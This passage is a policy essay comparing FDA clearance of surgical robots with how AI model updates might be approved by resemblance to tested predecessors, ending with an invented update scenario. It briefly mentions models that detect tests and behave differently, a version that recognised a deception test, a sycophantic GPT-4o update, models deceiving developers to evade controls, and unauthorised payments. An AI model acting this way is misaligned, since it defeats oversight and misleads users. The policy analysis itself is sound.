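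AI developers have explicitly argued from equivalence for some lesser models and new products. OpenAI did so to justify not running the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, to assign dots its ratings and to explain why GPT-4.1 had no system card. Equivalence was also part of Anthropic's argument about Opus 5 and, according to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested both models as well.

A company implies that a new model resembles its predecessor when it keeps its old safeguards for an update. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Keeping the same measures can be sensible if new tests show that they still work, and OpenAI did publish new safety results for GPT-5.1. The GPT-4o release relied on a weaker assumption, that an update to a familiar model would not create a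 new kind of harm.

Resemblance to an older model has little effect on whether developers test a flagship for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran new tests on the flagships in the table, usually with outside help. The developers' testing shortcuts are easiest to defend when a weaker model stays well below a threshold that a stronger one also did not reach. Refusals and honesty changed sharply between models with nearly the same abilities, so shortcuts are hardest to defend there.

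## Which lessons carry over from surgical robots to AI models?

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind the process for new drugs, which companies must test on patients before the agency allows their sale. Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, wants this kind of approval process. According to Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the Trump administration might release advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug.

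The FDA cleared surgical robots through the shorter 510(k) route, as it does most medical devices it reviews. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart in 2026, and a regulator that had to approve both would soon want a shorter route too. The FDA's experience with devices is therefore probably a better guide than its experience with drugs to how approval of AI models would work in practice.

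### Where approval fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must test a product before taking the next step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The company tests more than it otherwise would because a poor result can keep the product off the market. It also has a reason to behave well afterwards because it will need permission for its next product.

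Drugs suit this system for several reasons that apply less well to AI:

- A drug is a fixed molecule. Other people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software after release, and either change can make it more dangerous.
- Researchers know which harms to look for in a drug, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Some harms from AI may be ones that nobody has imagined. Banks faced stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
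- Drug trials involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, so a company can hardly hide one. An AI developer can test in private. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable.
- A failed drug does little harm on the shelf, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks and the difficulty of enforcement perhaps the greatest obstacles. Testing has improved since they wrote. For example, SecureBio could tell OpenAI exactly how often an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused dangerous requests. But nobody can yet turn such a result into a reliable probability of catastrophe.

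They mention equivalence only briefly, noting that a new model with much the same design and training data as an existing one might not count as new. Whether it counts as new would also affect how a regulator pools evidence. Thousands of patients receive the same hip implant, so researchers can combine their results. If a regulator treated four versions of an AI model as one product, it could pool their records too, but a good record for the first version might hide a fault in the fourth. If it treated them as four products, each would start with no record.

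Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few large companies may be able to do it, and it uses so much computing power that data-centre owners could detect it. Drug regulation developed gradually. In 1906 Congress let the government remove bad drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the weakness of learning gradually is that the first AI disaster may be irreversible.

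### Making companies produce information

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI policy can learn a lot from how the FDA makes companies produce information. Drug makers had little reason to find out how their products worked until they needed evidence to enter the market. They then paid for the research, and doctors, insurers and academics could use the results. The institute, which studies AI policy, reached this view after bringing together former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists.

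Intuitive provided the least evidence for its surgical robots when it could rely on their resemblance to earlier devices. It ran a controlled study for the 2000 clearance but listed no patient data for gynaecology in 2005. The main drawback of approval by equivalence may therefore be that companies don't run studies they otherwise would. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar weakness, since a model considered similarly safe to another can skip outside testing and the public summary.

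The institute also finds that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises.

The AI Now Institute also thinks developers should have to show that their products work, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. This requirement is hard to apply to general-purpose models, whose developers seldom make specific, testable claims. Partly for this reason, the institute thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the models they are built on. It suggests that regulators of those models look to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

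This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, which depend on the application. It is less persuasive for help with biological weapons, because a developer can test for that before anyone builds on the model, and waiting to test each application would mean repeating the same test.

Documentation makes development slower and more expensive, and a startup may fear revealing its plans to larger rivals. The institute also warns that the FDA depends partly on fees from the companies it regulates, which gives those companies leverage over the agency.

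American policy has moved some way towards producing information. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, "a visibility bill at heart" because it relies on reports and independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

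### The case against prior approval

Opponents argue that waiting for proof of safety can kill people. Out of Control gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. The public blames officials when an approved drug does harm, but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented. Delaying an AI model could slow progress in medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once.

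The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of research and trials. The FDA took an average of 144 days to decide on 510(k)s, but even that is nearly twice the time between OpenAI's two flagship releases. Requiring approval at this speed for every update would be unworkable, which is a good reason to allow some reliance on earlier tests.

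Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to add little security and to harm innovation and competition. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that an approval body would punish companies the government dislikes. *Out of Control* adds that requiring permission to release a tool that generates speech may violate the First Amendment.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval procedures can give developers enough legal protection, even if the Constitution protects a model's output. It also describes how American aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design once and then let the manufacturer build copies. That arrangement suits identical copies of an AI model very well, but it does not settle how to handle an update, which changes the design.

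### Comparing robots and AI models

| | Surgical robots | AI models | Approval by equivalence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Kinds of surgery named on a label | Almost any task | Riskier for AI |
| What a comparison reveals | Reach, force and wear | Abilities, but not always behaviour | Riskier for AI |
| Spread of a fault | One patient at a time | Every user of that version | Riskier for AI |
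| Worst harm | Death of the patient | Possibly mass casualties | Riskier for AI |
| Incident records | Millions of reports in MAUDE | A few new reporting laws | Riskier for AI |
| Repeating a test | New patients, sometimes years of follow-up | Often only computing time | Less necessary for AI |
| Withdrawal | Hospital by hospital | Often a switch back to the old version | Safer for AI |
| Records of use | MAUDE lacks the number of operations | The developer can log every request | Safer for AI |

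The most important difference may be how quickly a fault can affect many people. Over 14 years, reported arcing injuries affected about one da Vinci operation in 9,000. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. If each gave a model one task a week, an equally common fault would affect about 55,000 people in the first week.

A shared model also makes failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different programs, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average, ten hospitals will be affected, and the chance that all of them will be is practically zero. If they all use the same model, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be affected at once.

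The FDA could tolerate some uncertainty about rare faults in the da Vinci robot because each injury was confined to one patient, and later reports could lead to a repair. A regulator of AI models cannot rely on later reports if the first failure might be the release of a dangerous virus. Publishing a model's parameters is also irreversible, even if nobody has misused them yet.

Incident reporting is too new to make up for weak testing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting rules for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws like these, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

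The rules may also miss a lot. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, a "critical safety incident" means:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

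The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits none of these. MAUDE casts a wider net, since it includes many malfunctions that hurt nobody.

AI developers can test for rare faults more easily than device makers can. To rule out a fault as rare as one in 9,000, a surgical trial would need about 27,000 patients. A developer can run 27,000 simulated tasks without putting anyone at risk, and run them again on the next version. This weakens the case for skipping automated tests. Some tests still need scarce experts, such as biologists who judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory. Simulations can also mislead if a model detects that it is in one and behaves differently.

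Companies can also usually withdraw an AI model faster than a medical device. OpenAI began to remove the faulty GPT-4o update three days after completing its release, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation. Most of those three days probably went on recognising the problem, since a company that still has the old version can switch back within hours. However, a company can't withdraw copies of a model once people have downloaded its parameters.

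MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, which has hampered every study of the database. An AI developer could avoid this problem by using logs to count the tasks a model has performed and calculate its fault rate. The developer could also search the logs for faults that nobody reported. But logs will not show what a user later does in a laboratory, and searching them intrudes on users' privacy.

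### When retesting delays a safety fix

If every update needed a full reassessment, repairs would have to wait too. Suppose that a known fault harms *h* people a day and a full reassessment takes *D* days. There is a probability *q* that the repair introduces a new fault that only the full tests would catch, and that fault would harm *H* people before the developer withdrew it. Waiting does less harm than releasing the repair at once only if:

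*q* × *H* > *h* × *D*

If the known fault harms 100 people a day and the tests take 30 days, waiting harms 3,000 people. If the repair has a 2% chance of introducing a new fault, that fault would have to harm more than 150,000 people to justify the wait. A narrow repair should therefore usually be released after a few targeted tests, with the remaining tests run afterward.

The answer changes if the new fault could be catastrophic, because *H* may then be very large. It also changes if the developer can switch off the faulty feature or return to an earlier version, since *h* then falls to nearly zero and there is time for full testing.

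The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls a "standout innovation", are one way to prepare for such repairs. The doctors who criticised the agency in RealClearHealth would probably want more flexibility, because they think its rules are still written for a product that stays the same. An AI regulator could let developers add a filter or restore a lost refusal under such a plan, but require a new review for any change that gives the model more abilities.

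### Five rules for relying on resemblance

**Developers should compare each update with a fixed, fully tested version.** This stops small losses of safety from adding up, as they can along a chain of predicates. The developer has to keep the fixed version available to run new tests on both. It also has to repeat the full assessment when an update is worse than the fixed version by more than a set margin. Startups have the most reason to object, because a company with no fully tested model would have to run every test first. The EU's device rules favour established manufacturers in the same way.

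**Every model should have to meet a minimum standard.** DePuy's failed hip implant descended from implants that were themselves poor, so closely resembling them did not make it safe. A minimum also limits how far quality can fall if a developer keeps replacing its reference with a slightly worse one.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft proposal from Anthropic uses the same figures as the threshold for blocking a model. The bill's definition would not cover harm to many people in separate incidents, which is how most surgical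 robot injuries occurred.

Nobody can calculate these risks precisely, so a usable minimum would probably have to be a test result, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. *Out of Control* raises the objection that someone must decide what counts as safe. The minimum also has to bind every developer, because a careful one might object if its rivals could ignore it.

**Regulators should treat a new use as a new product.** The 2005 gynaecology clearance relied on a study of gallbladder and heartburn surgery, which could not show what would happen to women with cervical cancer. An AI model has no fixed list of uses, but a regulator can look at which tools the model controls, how long it works unsupervised and who has access to it.

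The July FRONTIER text takes roughly this approach. It counts a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers retrain the model and publishing its parameters. These all concern deployment, so the definition might not cover a retrained model that people use in the same way, unless it counts as a new model.

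The burden depends on which new features officials decide to cover, since developers add them constantly. Companies that build on other developers' models would have the strongest complaint. They often add the tools themselves but, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, may lack the expertise and information to test the result properly.

**A reference model should lose its status when someone finds a relevant fault in it.** Kadakia and colleagues found that many devices with serious recalls had a predicate with a serious recall of its own. The EU's Code gives an AI developer six months to find another reference model or finish the missing tests. That seems too long for automated tests, most of which take days, and 30 days would be more reasonable.

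Under the July FRONTIER text, an independent verification organisation would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Businesses that depend on the newer models would suffer if a developer had to withdraw them suddenly. The rule also gives a developer a reason not to search thoroughly for faults in its own reference model, so outside testers need access to that model too.

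**Regulators should require follow-up evidence by a set date.** The FDA first cleared da Vinci for prostate removal in 2001 but did not accept evidence on survival for the label until 2024. Drug companies' record on promised studies suggests that a deadline needs an automatic penalty, such as losing permission to offer the feature. The Cato Institute worries that officials could favour or punish particular companies, and a fixed penalty would also leave them less room to do so. But the developer would have to keep and search usage records, and customers with confidential data may object. A developer that publishes its model's parameters could not collect most of those records.

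### An imagined update

Suppose a developer fully tested version 4.0 of a model in March and has since released two small updates. In September it wants to release version 4.3, which it has retrained on users' ratings. The new version can also send email and make payments, and its parameters will stay private. The developer may rely on an old ability test only if the new version scores no more than three percentage points higher than version 4.0. The figures are invented.

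| Test | 4.0 (reference) | 4.2 (on sale) | 4.3 (proposed) | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks solved | 42% | 41% | 41% | Keeps the result of a long laboratory study, with one added test |
| Cyberattack tasks solved | 50% | 52% | 54% | Reruns all the cyber tests |
| Dangerous requests refused, out of 1,000 | 997 | 996 | 970 | Corrects the model and tests it again |
| Deceiving users | Passed a faulty test | Relied on 4.0 | Unknown | Runs a corrected test on 4.2 and 4.3 |
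| Email and payments | Not available | Not available | New | Tests them as a new product |

In the laboratory study, novices attempted difficult procedures with the help of version 4.0. Repeating the study would take months, and version 4.3 adds no knowledge of biology, so the developer can keep the result. But a model that can send email and make payments could order DNA for someone, so the developer tests whether version 4.3 would do so.

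If the developer had compared 4.3 with the last release, 4.2, the two-point rise in the cyber score would have passed. But the score is four points above the reference, so the developer has to run the full tests and bring in outside specialists.

Version 4.3 does not meet the minimum standard for dangerous requests, which is a failure rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence. To meet that standard in a test of 1,000 requests, a model can fail at most four times, and this one failed 30 times. After correcting it, the developer should rerun all the automated tests, because the extra training may have changed something else.

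In August, an outside researcher found that version 4.0 had recognised the deception test as a test, so that version can no longer serve as a reference for deception, though it still can for biology. Customers are already using 4.2, so the developer has 30 days to test that version too.

For payments, the developer wants to show that the model spends money without permission in fewer than one task in 10,000. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 simulated tasks with no unauthorized payments. It then offers the feature to 1% of customers and has 90 days to report what happened with real money. If it misses the deadline, it must switch the feature off.

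If 4.3 also contained an urgent repair for a fault in 4.2, the developer should release the repair separately. Otherwise customers would have to wait for the unrelated cyber and payment tests before getting it.

Someone outside the company should check these decisions, since the developer saves money whenever it finds that an old result still applies. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
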